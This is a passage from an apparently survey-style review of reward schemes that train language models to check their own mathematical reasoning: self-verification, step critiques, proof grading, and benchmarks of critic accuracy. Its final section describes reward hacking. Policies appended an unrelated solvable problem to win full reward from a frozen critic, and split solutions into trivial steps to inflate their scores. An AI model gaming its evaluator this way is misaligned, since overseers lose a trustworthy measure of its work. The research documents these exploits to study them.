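The policy trained only on known answers solved 41.7% of problems, so its 46.6% verification accuracy is close to what it would have scored by approving every solution. The RISE policy's average accuracy is almost the same as the average for the better of two fixed verdicts, approving everything or rejecting everything. It learned to tell right answers from wrong ones on AMC 2023 and MATH-500, where it beat the better fixed verdict by 17 and 9 points. On AIME and Minerva, rejecting every solution would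 have been more accurate. Part of the overall gain must therefore come from rejecting solutions more often.

RISE raised average problem-solving accuracy only slightly, from 24.0% to 24.4% for the 1.5B policy, from 32.5% to 33.5% for the 3B policy, and from 41.7% to 42.9% for the 7B policy. About four fifths of the 7B gain came from AMC 2023, and accuracy on each of the other four test sets changed by less than half a percentage point.

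The checks were more useful for choosing among answers. When the 7B policy sampled four solutions and weighted each solution's vote by the policy's own verdict on it, accuracy was 1.9 points higher than with an unweighted vote. For the 3B policy, the difference was only 0.2 points.

The solutions a policy practices checking also matter. Liu and colleagues trained a policy to check solutions that another policy had written in advance. This policy solved problems just as well but was much worse at checking its own work, probably because its typical mistakes changed as it learned.

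In one example from the paper, the RISE policy checks its answer better than the policy trained on known answers. The problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The policy trained on known answers proposes 222 and checks that it is even and that its digits add up to a multiple of 3. These tests are enough to show that 222 is a multiple of 6, but not that it is a multiple of 30. The RISE policy proposes 2220 and checks that it ends in 0 and that its digits add up to a multiple of 3.

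### Does practice in checking improve solving?

RISE always trains on solving and checking together, so it can't show what checking contributes by itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of checking alone in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) by training policies only to judge their own answers.

In each update, the policy answers 128 problems eight times each, and a program marks the answers. Malformed and overlong outputs are discarded, along with problems on which every answer was wrong. The policy then judges 128 of the remaining answers eight times each. These answers come from a variety of problems, and half are right and half wrong. GRPO gives each judgement one reward, based on whether it matches the program's mark, and gives none for solving the problem or for individual steps.

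They compared this with 1,000 updates of ordinary training on known answers, and with three ways of combining solving and checking. "Mixed" trains on both in every update, as RISE does. "Checking first" trains on checking for 400 updates, then on solving for 600. "Alternating" switches to checking after every few solving updates. The table shows average problem-solving accuracy across six mathematics test sets.

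| Training | 1.5B policy | 3B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Checking only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Mixed | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Checking first | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Training only on checking worked about as well as training on solving. The 1.5B policy's training curves show its solving accuracy rising while it practised only checking, so the similar results aren't simply due to both methods leaving the policy unchanged.

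One possible reason is that language models asked to verify a solution tend to work out their own answer and compare the two, as Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *S2R*. A reward for the right verdict then also rewards the reasoning that produced the right answer. Learning to check would therefore give the policy more practice at solving problems, without necessarily making it better at finding faults in a given line of reasoning.

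Chen and colleagues found some evidence that fault-finding improves too. They took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, used GPT-4.1 to insert mistakes, and had 7B policies continue from there. The policy trained on checking reached the right answer more often than both the original model and the policy trained on solving. Reaching the right answer required detecting the inserted mistake or at least not relying on it.

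The policies trained on checking also wrote shorter solutions. At 7B, they averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 for policies trained on solving. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the policies replacing aimless checks with better-timed ones. Another possibility is that training on solving made solutions longer, while training on checking never rewarded long ones.

The case for training on checking is weaker for the 7B policy than for smaller ones. Training on checking alone scored half a point below training on solving alone, and its advantage in judging nearly disappeared. When the policies judged solutions written by a different model, the 1.5B policy was right 62.3% of the time after training on checking and 46.0% after training on solving. For the 7B policy, the figures were 69.5% and 68.8%. This weakens the researchers' claim that learning to solve does not teach a policy to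 verify, at least for larger models.

The evidence best supports alternating training for practical use, since it beat training on solving alone at every model size, by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points. But the 3B policy did no better with alternating training than with checking alone, and its score on AMC 2023 fell from 50.9 to 47.7. The researchers do not report how much the results vary across training seeds. Checking also adds computation, because the policy has to write answers before it can judge them, so runs with the same number of updates can require different amounts of computation.

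*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) applies a similar idea to a much larger model, which has 560 billion parameters and is trained for reasoning and tool use. When the model's progress on solving problems stalls, the team starts a phase in which the model judges its own recent attempts. This phase emphasises difficult cases, and the quality of each attempt affects how much the model's judgement of it counts. The team intends this link to stop the model from improving its verification reward through shortcuts that don't help it solve problems.

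Switching from solving to judging could help when the model fails every attempt at a problem. Solving then provides no learning signal, but judgements of those attempts may still differ, which would provide a signal. The team says judging is easier than solving and usually earns higher rewards.

The LongCat team reports that the phase made training converge faster and improved problem solving, but gives no figures with this claim. The claim also does not independently confirm Chen and colleagues' results, since several of those researchers also work at Meituan. The phase involves judging whole attempts rather than reasoning steps, and the team relies mainly on outcome rewards throughout training.

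### Trying again after a failed check

A check can also determine what the policy does next. In S2R, the policy writes a solution and then a verification of it. The policy writes another solution if the verification ends in "incorrect" and stops if it ends in "correct". One output can therefore contain several complete attempts, each followed by a verification.

Language models don't reliably follow this pattern without preparation, so Ma and colleagues started with supervised fine-tuning. They built examples with one to four attempts, using the model's own wrong solutions as the failed attempts and including more of them for harder problems. The loss covered only the verifications and the final correct solution, so the model did not learn to imitate the failed attempts.

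Ma and colleagues also tried two kinds of verification for these examples. In the first, the model solves the problem again and compares answers. In the second, it must check the answer without solving the problem again, for example by substituting a proposed root back into an equation. They preferred the second kind because a model that reuses its original approach may make the same mistake again.

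The reinforcement learning experiments compared two rewards. The outcome reward gives the whole output +1 if its last answer is right and −1 otherwise. The other reward, called process-level, scores every attempt and every verification, giving +1 for a right answer or a correct verdict and −1 otherwise.

Suppose a policy first writes Solution B, correctly rejects it, then writes a valid solution and accepts it. The process-level rewards for these four steps are −1, +1, +1 and +1. The outcome reward would give all four steps the same +1, including the faulty first attempt.

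To turn these rewards into advantages, Ma and colleagues compare each part with others that have the same history of rewards. The second attempt above follows a failed attempt and a correct rejection, so its history is (−1, +1). If four attempts share this history and only one gets the right answer, their average reward is −0.5. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5, and each failure has an advantage of −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5. This comparison is fairer than one across all attempts, because a policy that has rejected a wrong first answer is in a different position from one that is just starting. A small extra term keeps the policy close to how it was before this training.

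The invalid addition in Solution B and the valid steps before it all receive the same −1, so "process-level" here doesn't mean that each reasoning step gets its own reward. As in RISE, a verification that rejects Solution A is penalised because Solution A's answer is right.

Ma and colleagues found that the process-level reward was particularly good at making intermediate attempts and verifications more accurate, which they think helps weaker models. The outcome reward left the policy freer to explore and suited stronger models better. It does not penalise a wrong verification that leads to a better second attempt, as the process-level reward does.

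With about 3,100 examples for fine-tuning and 10,000 problems for reinforcement learning, S2R raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 81.6%. Most of this gain probably doesn't depend on self-correction. Rahman and colleagues got the same base model to 79.0% by fine-tuning it on ordinary worked solutions, though they used far more examples. In a closer comparison, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned it on a similar number of long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview and reached 80.2%, solving only seven fewer of the 500 problems than S2R.

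### A critique after every step

In the methods described so far, the policy finishes a solution before checking it. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes a critique after each step, with a short justification and a verdict of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. It can read the critique before writing the next step, so it can avoid carrying a mistake through the rest of the solution.

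Their 1.5B policy first learned the format from about 5,000 examples. They sampled solutions from the policy, had GPT-5 critique every step, and discarded examples in which GPT-5's verdict on the final answer disagreed with the known answer. GPT-5's step verdicts therefore influence the policy at this stage, but reinforcement learning uses no step labels. It has three rewards:

- The solving reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.
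- The critique reward is 1 if the last verdict agrees with whether the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.
- The format reward is the share of steps that have a properly written critique.

The solving and format rewards apply to every token. The critique reward applies to all the tokens in critiques and no others, so if the last verdict is right, every critique in the solution becomes more likely, including any that misjudged an earlier step. Xu and colleagues first train without the critique reward, then alternate between training on solving and training on critiques, switching every 40 updates, because the two goals can conflict.

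In Solution A, the last verdict should be 1 because the answer is 3/4. A policy that accepts the answer earns the critique reward whether it accepts or rejects the invalid cancelling in the first step. Rejecting the cancelling is the better critique, but it earns no extra reward.

The intermediate verdicts still became more accurate. Human step labels were not available, so the researchers compared the verdicts with those of GPT-5-mini:

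| Policy | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 94.3% | 31.1% | 45.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, no critique reward | 93.9% | 31.6% | 46.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, with critique reward | 85.1% | 57.3% | 67.4 |

F1 has the same form as the ProcessBench score, but here it covers every step and uses a model's labels, so the figures aren't comparable with ProcessBench results. The second and third rows differ mainly in the critique reward, so they show that scoring only the last verdict can improve earlier verdicts. TIPS, the critic-training method of Fan and colleagues, relies on a similar effect.

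The policy's verdicts are still unreliable. It misses more than two in five wrong steps, and because most steps are correct, its rejections are often mistaken too. Averaged over the test sets, it rejected about 10,700 steps, of which GPT-5-mini judged only about 5,300 to be wrong. Penalising every rejected step during training would therefore penalise about as many correct steps as wrong ones.

GPT-5-mini's labels are imperfect too. Xu and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, to relabel the AIME 2024 steps. The two sets of labels matched on 88.1% of steps, but GPT-5-mini marked 19.2% of steps as incorrect and Claude only 10.1%. The policy's F1 on this set hardly changed, from 71.0 to 71.4, so the overall result doesn't depend on which model supplies the labels.

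The policy's critiques can catch specific errors, but they can also miss them. In a problem about the chance of winning a lottery, the policy proposed an invalid shortcut, 1 ÷ C(6, 2), then rejected the formula in its critique before reaching the right answer. In a physics problem, however, the policy wrote that 3 megaparsecs equal 3,000 parsecs and accepted this in its critique, although the correct number is 3 million.

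Writing critiques did not make the final policy better at solving problems. It answered 48.4% correctly when it wrote them and 48.5% when prompted to omit them. Either the policy rarely needed the critiques to recover from a mistake, or the harm from errors in them offset their benefits. Training did raise accuracy from the original model's 41.2%, but ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers could have produced the same gain. Xu and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the policy trained without the critique reward.

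Xu and colleagues also tested a version in which the verdicts on intermediate steps reward the reasoning, which they never do in the main method. As in the global step reward that Rahman and colleagues tested, each step's advantage included a sum of the standardised verdicts on later steps. Xu and colleagues gave this sum a weight of 0.5. This version is the only method in this group that gives reasoning steps their own rewards, and no anchor checks those rewards individually.

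The extra step reward raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 49.6% with one attempt per problem, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 67.6% to 67.1%. Most of the single-attempt gain came from the two smallest test sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. When the researchers repeated the AMC test many times with the original policy, it averaged 62.3% instead of the 60.5% in the main comparison, so nearly half of the 3.7-point gain on AMC could be due to a baseline score that was low by chance. They concluded that the step reward produced no robust improvement.

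The errors in the verdicts may explain this, but so may the formula. Solutions in the critique tests averaged about 180 short steps, so the sum for an early step depends on many verdicts about other steps. A correct step can receive a low advantage because the policy made mistakes much later. This way of using self-critiques as step rewards didn't clearly help, but the experiment doesn't rule out that other ways would.

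### Grading one's own proofs

Many problems in mathematics require a proof, so there is no final answer for a program to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) bases its training on expert grades and trains three roles in turn. A verifier finds faults in proofs, a meta-verifier checks whether those faults are real, and a prover writes proofs and grades its own work.

They collected 17,503 problems from online archives of mathematics contests and had a model write proofs for them. Experts graded a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. The verifier reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a grade. Its reward is

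format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where s′ is the verifier's grade, s is the expert's grade, and "format" is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. Giving 0.5 to a proof that deserves 0 earns 0.5, and giving it 1 earns nothing.

This reward depends on the verdict and not on the rationale, as in the training of many critics covered earlier. A verifier could therefore correctly grade a flawed proof 0 while citing a fault the proof doesn't contain.

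Shao and colleagues address this weakness with the meta-verifier. Experts graded the verifier's analyses on the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the verifier's grade for the proof. The meta-verifier learned to predict the experts' grades, and its score became another factor in the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in grading proofs. Because the meta-verifier measured this improvement, some of it may reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

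With the verifier in place, the researchers trained the prover. They had found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The prover therefore has to follow its proof with a self-analysis in the verifier's format, and both parts affect its reward:

R = format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m)

Now s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the prover's own grade, and m is the meta-verification score for the self-analysis. The table shows the reward in several cases where the format is correct.

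| Verifier's grade | Prover's own grade | Score of the self-analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | Any | 0 |

If a proof fails, the prover can receive a reward of up to 0.24 for admitting it, but nothing for claiming that the proof is correct. The reward for admitting failure is never higher than the reward for a partly successful proof, even one with a worthless self-analysis. The prover can therefore get a higher reward by finding and repairing faults while it is still working than by writing bad proofs and grading them accurately. The prompt includes the grading rules so that the prover can check its draft against them.

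GRPO applies this one reward to the whole output. The self-analysis discusses the key steps of the proof, but neither the verifier nor the formula assigns them separate rewards.

The trained prover can also revise a proof over several rounds. For problems from the 2024 shortlist of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), it received its previous proof and self-analysis and tried again until it gave itself full marks or reached a limit of eight attempts. Proof quality rose with the number of attempts allowed, and the proofs it graded highest were better than average. Both results rely on scores from the final verifier, which comes from the same training process as the prover.

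Experts graded the proofs in the main competition results:

| Competition | Result | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 solved, minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant. These results required a large search for each problem. The model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each one. It then picked the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses, and wrote a new proof from each pair. This continued until a proof passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds.

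The results show that a model trained this way can judge difficult proofs well enough to guide its own search. It is unclear how much the self-assessment reward contributed, because Shao and colleagues did not report a prover trained with the same resources but without the 0.24 term. A strong starting model, the verifier's rewards and the search could account for much of the performance.

As the prover improved, the researchers needed grades for proofs whose errors were harder to find. They had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used repeated meta-verification to test any fault it reported. If enough analyses with the lowest grade passed this test, the proof received that grade. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof received a 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them.

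In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but don't give a rate of agreement. As with the majority votes in *ScalePRM*, repeated analyses can't expose a fault that the verifier misses every time. The flawed proof then gets full marks, and the next verifier is trained on that label.

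## How often are step critics wrong?

How often step critics are wrong depends as much on the problems as on the critic. GPT-4o scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, and papers from 2025 still used that score for comparison. For 2026 models, Fan and colleagues report 79.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Instruct and 79.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which they only prompted to act as critics. GPT-5.4 scored 89.8 on grade-school problems but 69.1 on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH.

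In the same comparison, o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9. The gap probably reflects reasoning rather than a decline in critics since then, because "Instruct" usually marks a model that answers without long reasoning. Reasoning makes a large difference to critics. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from low to high increased its score on the paper's harder benchmark from 61.5 to 74.6.

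### Three benchmarks

| | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Grade-school to olympiad | Mostly easier ones, from PRM800K | 80 recent olympiad problems, mostly proofs |
| Solutions | From twelve open models | Correct solutions with inserted errors | From GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Task | Find the first error | Judge every step | Judge every step, or find the first error |
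| Source of labels | Human experts | A language model, with human checks | Human experts |

A language model inserted the errors in PRMBench, so their positions are known and every step has a label. But the inserted errors may not resemble those that models make on their own, and some of the original solutions may be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong.

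Hard2Verify does not use inserted errors, but it is small. Annotators spent over 500 hours on 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, with three rounds of review, and marked 42% of the steps as wrong. They also marked a step as wrong if it built on an earlier mistake. Under this rule, the last step of Solution A would be marked wrong because it uses the result of cancelling the 6s, although the addition itself is valid. A critic that scores well on Hard2Verify may therefore penalise more steps than a training scheme is designed to penalise.

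Critics that do well on ProcessBench can fail badly here. At finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a discriminative PRM, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 here, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 was the best critic of 2025, scoring 85.8 when judging every step. This score is again a harmonic mean, now of the accuracies on sound steps and wrong steps.

Frontier models have improved little on this benchmark since then. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the same prompt, and it scored 85.3. They then used their own prompt to have models list defects, each with a location, an explanation and quoted evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5.

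Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1 in the earlier tests, so the newer Gemini looks much worse. The prompt may explain the difference, because a critic that lists defects accepts every step it doesn't mention. The score of gpt-oss-120b also fell by about five points with this format, but GPT-5.4 lost only 1.4 points, so the effect varies by model.

### Missed errors and false alarms

A single score hides which kind of mistake a critic makes. The published figures are enough to work out the two accuracies behind it on Hard2Verify:

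| Critic | Sound steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.5% | 83.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, defect list | 89.9% | 62.5% | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 |

The weakest critics raise hardly any false alarms because they accept nearly everything. When a critic misses an error during training, the wrong step keeps its reward and the policy becomes more likely to repeat it. A false alarm denies a correct step its reward and can steer the policy away from a method that works.

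Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a solution. Suppose a critic wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, independently of one another. The probability that it flags no steps in a correct ten-step solution is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so it flags at least one step in about 40% of such solutions. In practice, critics like Khalifa and colleagues' tend to reject several steps in a row, so the false alarms may affect fewer solutions but more steps in each.

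The share of flags that are right depends on how many steps are wrong to begin with. Take 2,000 steps of which 5% are wrong, and a critic that catches 80% of the wrong steps and has the same 5% false alarm rate:

| | Steps | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 80 |
| Sound | 1,900 | 95 |
| Total | 2,000 | 175 |

Only 80 of the 175 flags (46%) are right. On Hard2Verify, where 42% of steps are wrong, 82% of Claude Opus 4.6's flags were right. If it judged a policy that gets only 5% of its steps wrong, and was as accurate on correct steps and on incorrect steps as before, about 25% of its flags would be right. The false alarm rate might be lower on easier problems, but a larger share of the critic's flags will still be mistaken as the policy improves.

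A reward can still be useful when most flags are wrong. In the example, a sound step keeps its reward 95% of the time and a wrong step 20% of the time. GRPO compares solutions with their group's average, so what matters is the difference between these rates, 0.75, where a perfect critic would have a difference of 1. Gupta and Joshi write this quantity as

J = 1 − (share of wrong outputs accepted) − (share of right outputs rejected)

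If the errors are random, a positive J slows learning without changing its direction, J = 0 stops it, and a negative J makes the policy worse. The two kinds of error aren't quite equally harmful. In a code generation experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy scored 20.8 with error-free rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of faulty ones. The rewards in this experiment judged whole programs, so the size of the effect may differ for steps.

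### Combining several critiques

One way to reduce false alarms is to act only when several critiques flag the same step. If two critiques had independent errors and both had to flag a step, the false alarm rate in the example would fall from 5% to 0.25%, but the catch rate would also fall, from 80% to 64%. About 93% of these shared flags would be right.

In practice, critics share many of their errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes. *ScalePRM*'s majority labels matched the researchers' own on 89% of steps, but agreement over a whole solution would be lower. The 788 hand-labelled steps come from 75 solutions of about ten steps each. If disagreements were independent across steps, the majority labels would match on every step of such a solution only 31% of the time. Labels from a single verification, which matched on 76% of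 steps, would do so only 6% of the time.

Majority voting hurt performance on Hard2Verify. Wang and colleagues combined lists of defects from several models and kept the steps that a majority had named. Between 86% and 93% of these flags were correct, but they covered only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps, because critics seldom named the same ones. Keeping every step that any critic had named worked much better, as did a discussion among three copies of gpt-oss-120b. The discussion scored 82.3, compared with 69.3 for the best single copy. *ScalePRM*'s verifiers had to give a verdict on every step, so they left fewer errors unmentioned, which probably explains why majority voting worked there.

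### Leaning towards "correct"

Random mistakes average out over many updates, but a critic that makes the same mistake every time keeps rewarding the same bad step. The most common bias is towards accepting wrong steps, which Pandit and colleagues found in nearly all weak critics. In a solution to a problem from the 2023 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at one point and then used it as if it held everywhere. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a stronger critic, still accepted the step and didn't mention the gap.

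The bias can persist in the newest models, at least outside mathematics. *Grounding Generative Verification in 3D Content* (2026) tested true-or-false judgements about 3D content. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, was right in 89.0% of cases where the correct verdict was "true" and 61.0% where it was "false". Gemini 3.8 Flash was about equally accurate on both, at 72.6% and 73.4%.

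Verifiers can also be too strict. In one test that Gupta and Joshi report, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong responses were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easy to spot.

### Judging a step by the final answer

A critic can also work backwards from the result instead of checking the step. *ScalePRM* gives this explanation for why a verifier that saw the correct answer produced worse training labels. The 788-step check doesn't test this explanation, because it compared majority labels only with single verifications made without the answer. A direct test would have the same verifier judge solutions like Solution A with and without the answer, and count how often it accepts the invalid step.

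Other results are mixed. In CAPO, giving the critic the correct answer improved the trained policy slightly, if at all. But Fan and colleagues' general-purpose critic got worse at judging steps as it learned to predict outcomes, and they suspect it had found a shortcut. Answers probably help a critic that checks the steps anyway and harm one that tends to skip the checking.

### Favouring outputs like its own

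*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) cites several studies in which models were too lenient towards their own solutions or those from their own model family. This matters for self-verification and for training schemes like *ScalePRM*'s, where the policy and critic are both Qwen models.

A critic's leniency towards its own solutions is hard to separate from the difficulty of the mistakes in them. On Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, which looks like favouritism. It also caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. But GPT-5 had the most trouble with Gemini's errors too, so they may be harder to spot. Pandit and colleagues tested only three models, too few to distinguish the two explanations well. Rewriting the same flawed solution in another model's style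 would isolate the effect of familiarity, because the mistake would stay the same.

### Problems the critic cannot solve

Critics do worse on harder problems, and Liu and colleagues conclude from earlier work that a model's ability to judge is closely related to its ability to reason. In a study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a verifier without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. Difficulty can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed errors. The false alarms would hurt training most on hard problems, where correct solutions are rare and the policy needs to learn from each one.

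Pandit and colleagues found that models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly, and so take a more hopeful view. This result shows only that the critics did better than approving every step, since a model that did so would be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly.

Finding an error also seems to be harder than confirming one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) had gpt-oss-120b judge either a whole solution or a single proposed error in it. Its AUROC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one, was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for proposed errors; guessing would give 0.5. The two tasks involve different sets of cases, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a critic may miss an error it would have recognised if it were pointed out.

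### Right verdicts and wrong rationales

The benchmark scores above measure only verdicts, so a critic can score well with poor rationales. Zhou and colleagues describe a case where Qwen3-8B checked a step that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. The critic repeated the wrong working in its rationale without redoing the sum, and accepted the step.

They suspected that the critic was already inclined towards a verdict before it wrote about the step. To test this, they had critics judge the same flawed solutions 16 times each. They then looked at the model's internal state just before it discussed the faulty step, and compared critiques that caught the error with critiques that missed it. Adding the average difference to the model's internal state made the critic stricter. In the example, it now did the sum, got x + 59 and rejected the step, so it evidently could have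 done the arithmetic the first time.

This shows that the critic's internal state before it writes a rationale influences the verdict, but not that the rationale has no influence. Fan and colleagues' critic learned almost nothing when it had to give labels without writing its reasoning, so the written reasoning has some effect on average. Making the critic stricter on every solution also caused more false alarms, which is why Zhou and colleagues' final method first estimates whether a solution is correct and then makes the critic stricter or more lenient.

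A judge can also reach a correct verdict with little checking. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) classifies the reasoning that judges gave after reading arguments about an answer. When gpt-oss had read both a proposer's case and a critic's, it tended to restate their claims as if it had verified them, even when its verdict was correct. Two Qwen3.5 models worked through the question themselves in essentially every correct verdict. Restating claims without checking them may stop producing correct verdicts when the policy's solutions change.

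The 3D study measured the gap directly by also requiring a correct explanation:

| Critic | Verdict alone | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.9% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.4% | 57.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and only a point below Astra on verdicts alone, but it came last of the three when explanations also counted. The same might happen among critics of mathematical steps, but *Grounding Generative Verification in 3D Content* doesn't test those. The grading rules for proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compare the errors a critic names with the labelled ones, which makes it harder to earn credit for rejecting a flawed proof for the wrong reason.

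Indirect evidence suggests that critics' explanations of mathematical errors are often informative. Wang and colleagues had a model write 1,920 solutions to problems from AIME 2026 and had a group of critics look for defects. The model then retried the 877 solutions with at least one flagged step. It got 71.2% right when it saw only the locations of the flagged steps and 76.2% when it also saw the critics' explanations of what was wrong and how serious it was. The explanations must have contained some correct information, though the improvement doesn't show how many of them were correct.

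### Long reasoning, other domains and a changing policy

ProcessBench and Hard2Verify use fairly tidy solutions, unlike the long exploratory work of reasoning models. DeltaBench is closer to that kind of work, with human labels on long reasoning about science, code and general questions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 scored 61.8 on DeltaBench and 83.9 on Hard2Verify, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.4 and 73.7. Flipping a coin for each step would score 50.

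A given false alarm rate also does more harm in longer solutions, because each step is another chance for a false alarm. The AIME solutions above averaged 154 steps, and the critics flagged 505 of the 1,536 that had the right answer. Some of these flags must mark real flaws that didn't affect the answer. But a false alarm rate of 0.26% per step would be enough to produce all 505, and the 5% rate in the earlier example would produce a flag in almost every solution.

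Step critics score lower outside mathematics, and their mistakes are less predictable. On a benchmark of agents using tools, Fan and colleagues' best critic located the first error in 49.1% of attempts, although it had scored 85.2 on ProcessBench. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of research and coding tasks. In coding, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. The three models' errors overlapped by only 16% to 21% on average, so combining different models may help more here than one would expect from the figure of two votes from nine judges. Because the models make different errors, changing the critic also changes which behaviour the policy is trained to avoid.

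All these benchmarks use fixed solutions, whereas a policy changes during training. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, so a critic's accuracy at the start of training may not last. That drop came only from using a stronger model to write the solutions. Training a policy on the critic's rewards can also teach it to produce whatever the critic wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi note that no study has directly measured how much fixed tests understate the resulting errors.

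## How do policies exploit a critic that reads their reasoning?

A critic's error becomes an exploit when the policy sometimes writes a flawed output that the critic rewards, because the reward makes that output more likely. Suppose a critic accepts empty solutions. The error has no effect on training if the policy never leaves a solution empty. But if the policy does so once in a hundred attempts at problems it can't solve, the empty solution may be the only one in its group to receive any reward, and GRPO then gives it a large advantage.

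When a policy exploits its critic, the measured reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen even when the critic is frozen. When a policy judges its own work, its updates can also make the judge more permissive.

### Appending, splitting and merging

*ScalePRM* describes three exploits that emerged when Rahman and colleagues trained a 7B policy against their frozen critics. In one, the policy attempted the assigned problem and then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. For example, the correct answer to one problem, the length of a walk including a stop at a coffee shop, is 204 minutes. The policy answered 2.5, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The critic gave this response the full reward of 1, apparently because it judged the matrix problem instead.

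Within 50 to 100 updates, the two critics that judge steps were giving nearly every solution full reward, and the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell almost to zero. Writing rationales did not protect the critic. The version that judged only the answer lasted longest, until about update 400. The format rules in the main experiments block this exploit by allowing only one final answer with nothing after it, but they don't make the critic better at identifying which problem a solution addresses.

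The policy also learned to split its work into trivial steps under step averaging, which bases 40% of the reward on the share of steps the critic accepts and 60% on the final verdict. One bad step in four gives a share of 0.75. If the policy divides the three good steps into nine, only one step in ten is bad and the share rises to 0.90, although the mistake is still there. If the critic accepts the final answer, the total reward rises from 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 = 0.90 to 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 = 0.96. When the critic accepts every answer in a group, the rewards differ only in the share of accepted steps, so even small differences in that share determine which solutions become more likely.

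The policy took 19 steps to solve a problem about number bases at update 80, and 39 steps to reach the same answer at update 270. The new steps included separate remarks that each of two numbers in the problem is written in base b. Even a perfect critic would have accepted these steps, because they are correct. The fault is in the reward formula, which scores the policy on the proportion of its steps that are correct, whether or not they contribute anything.

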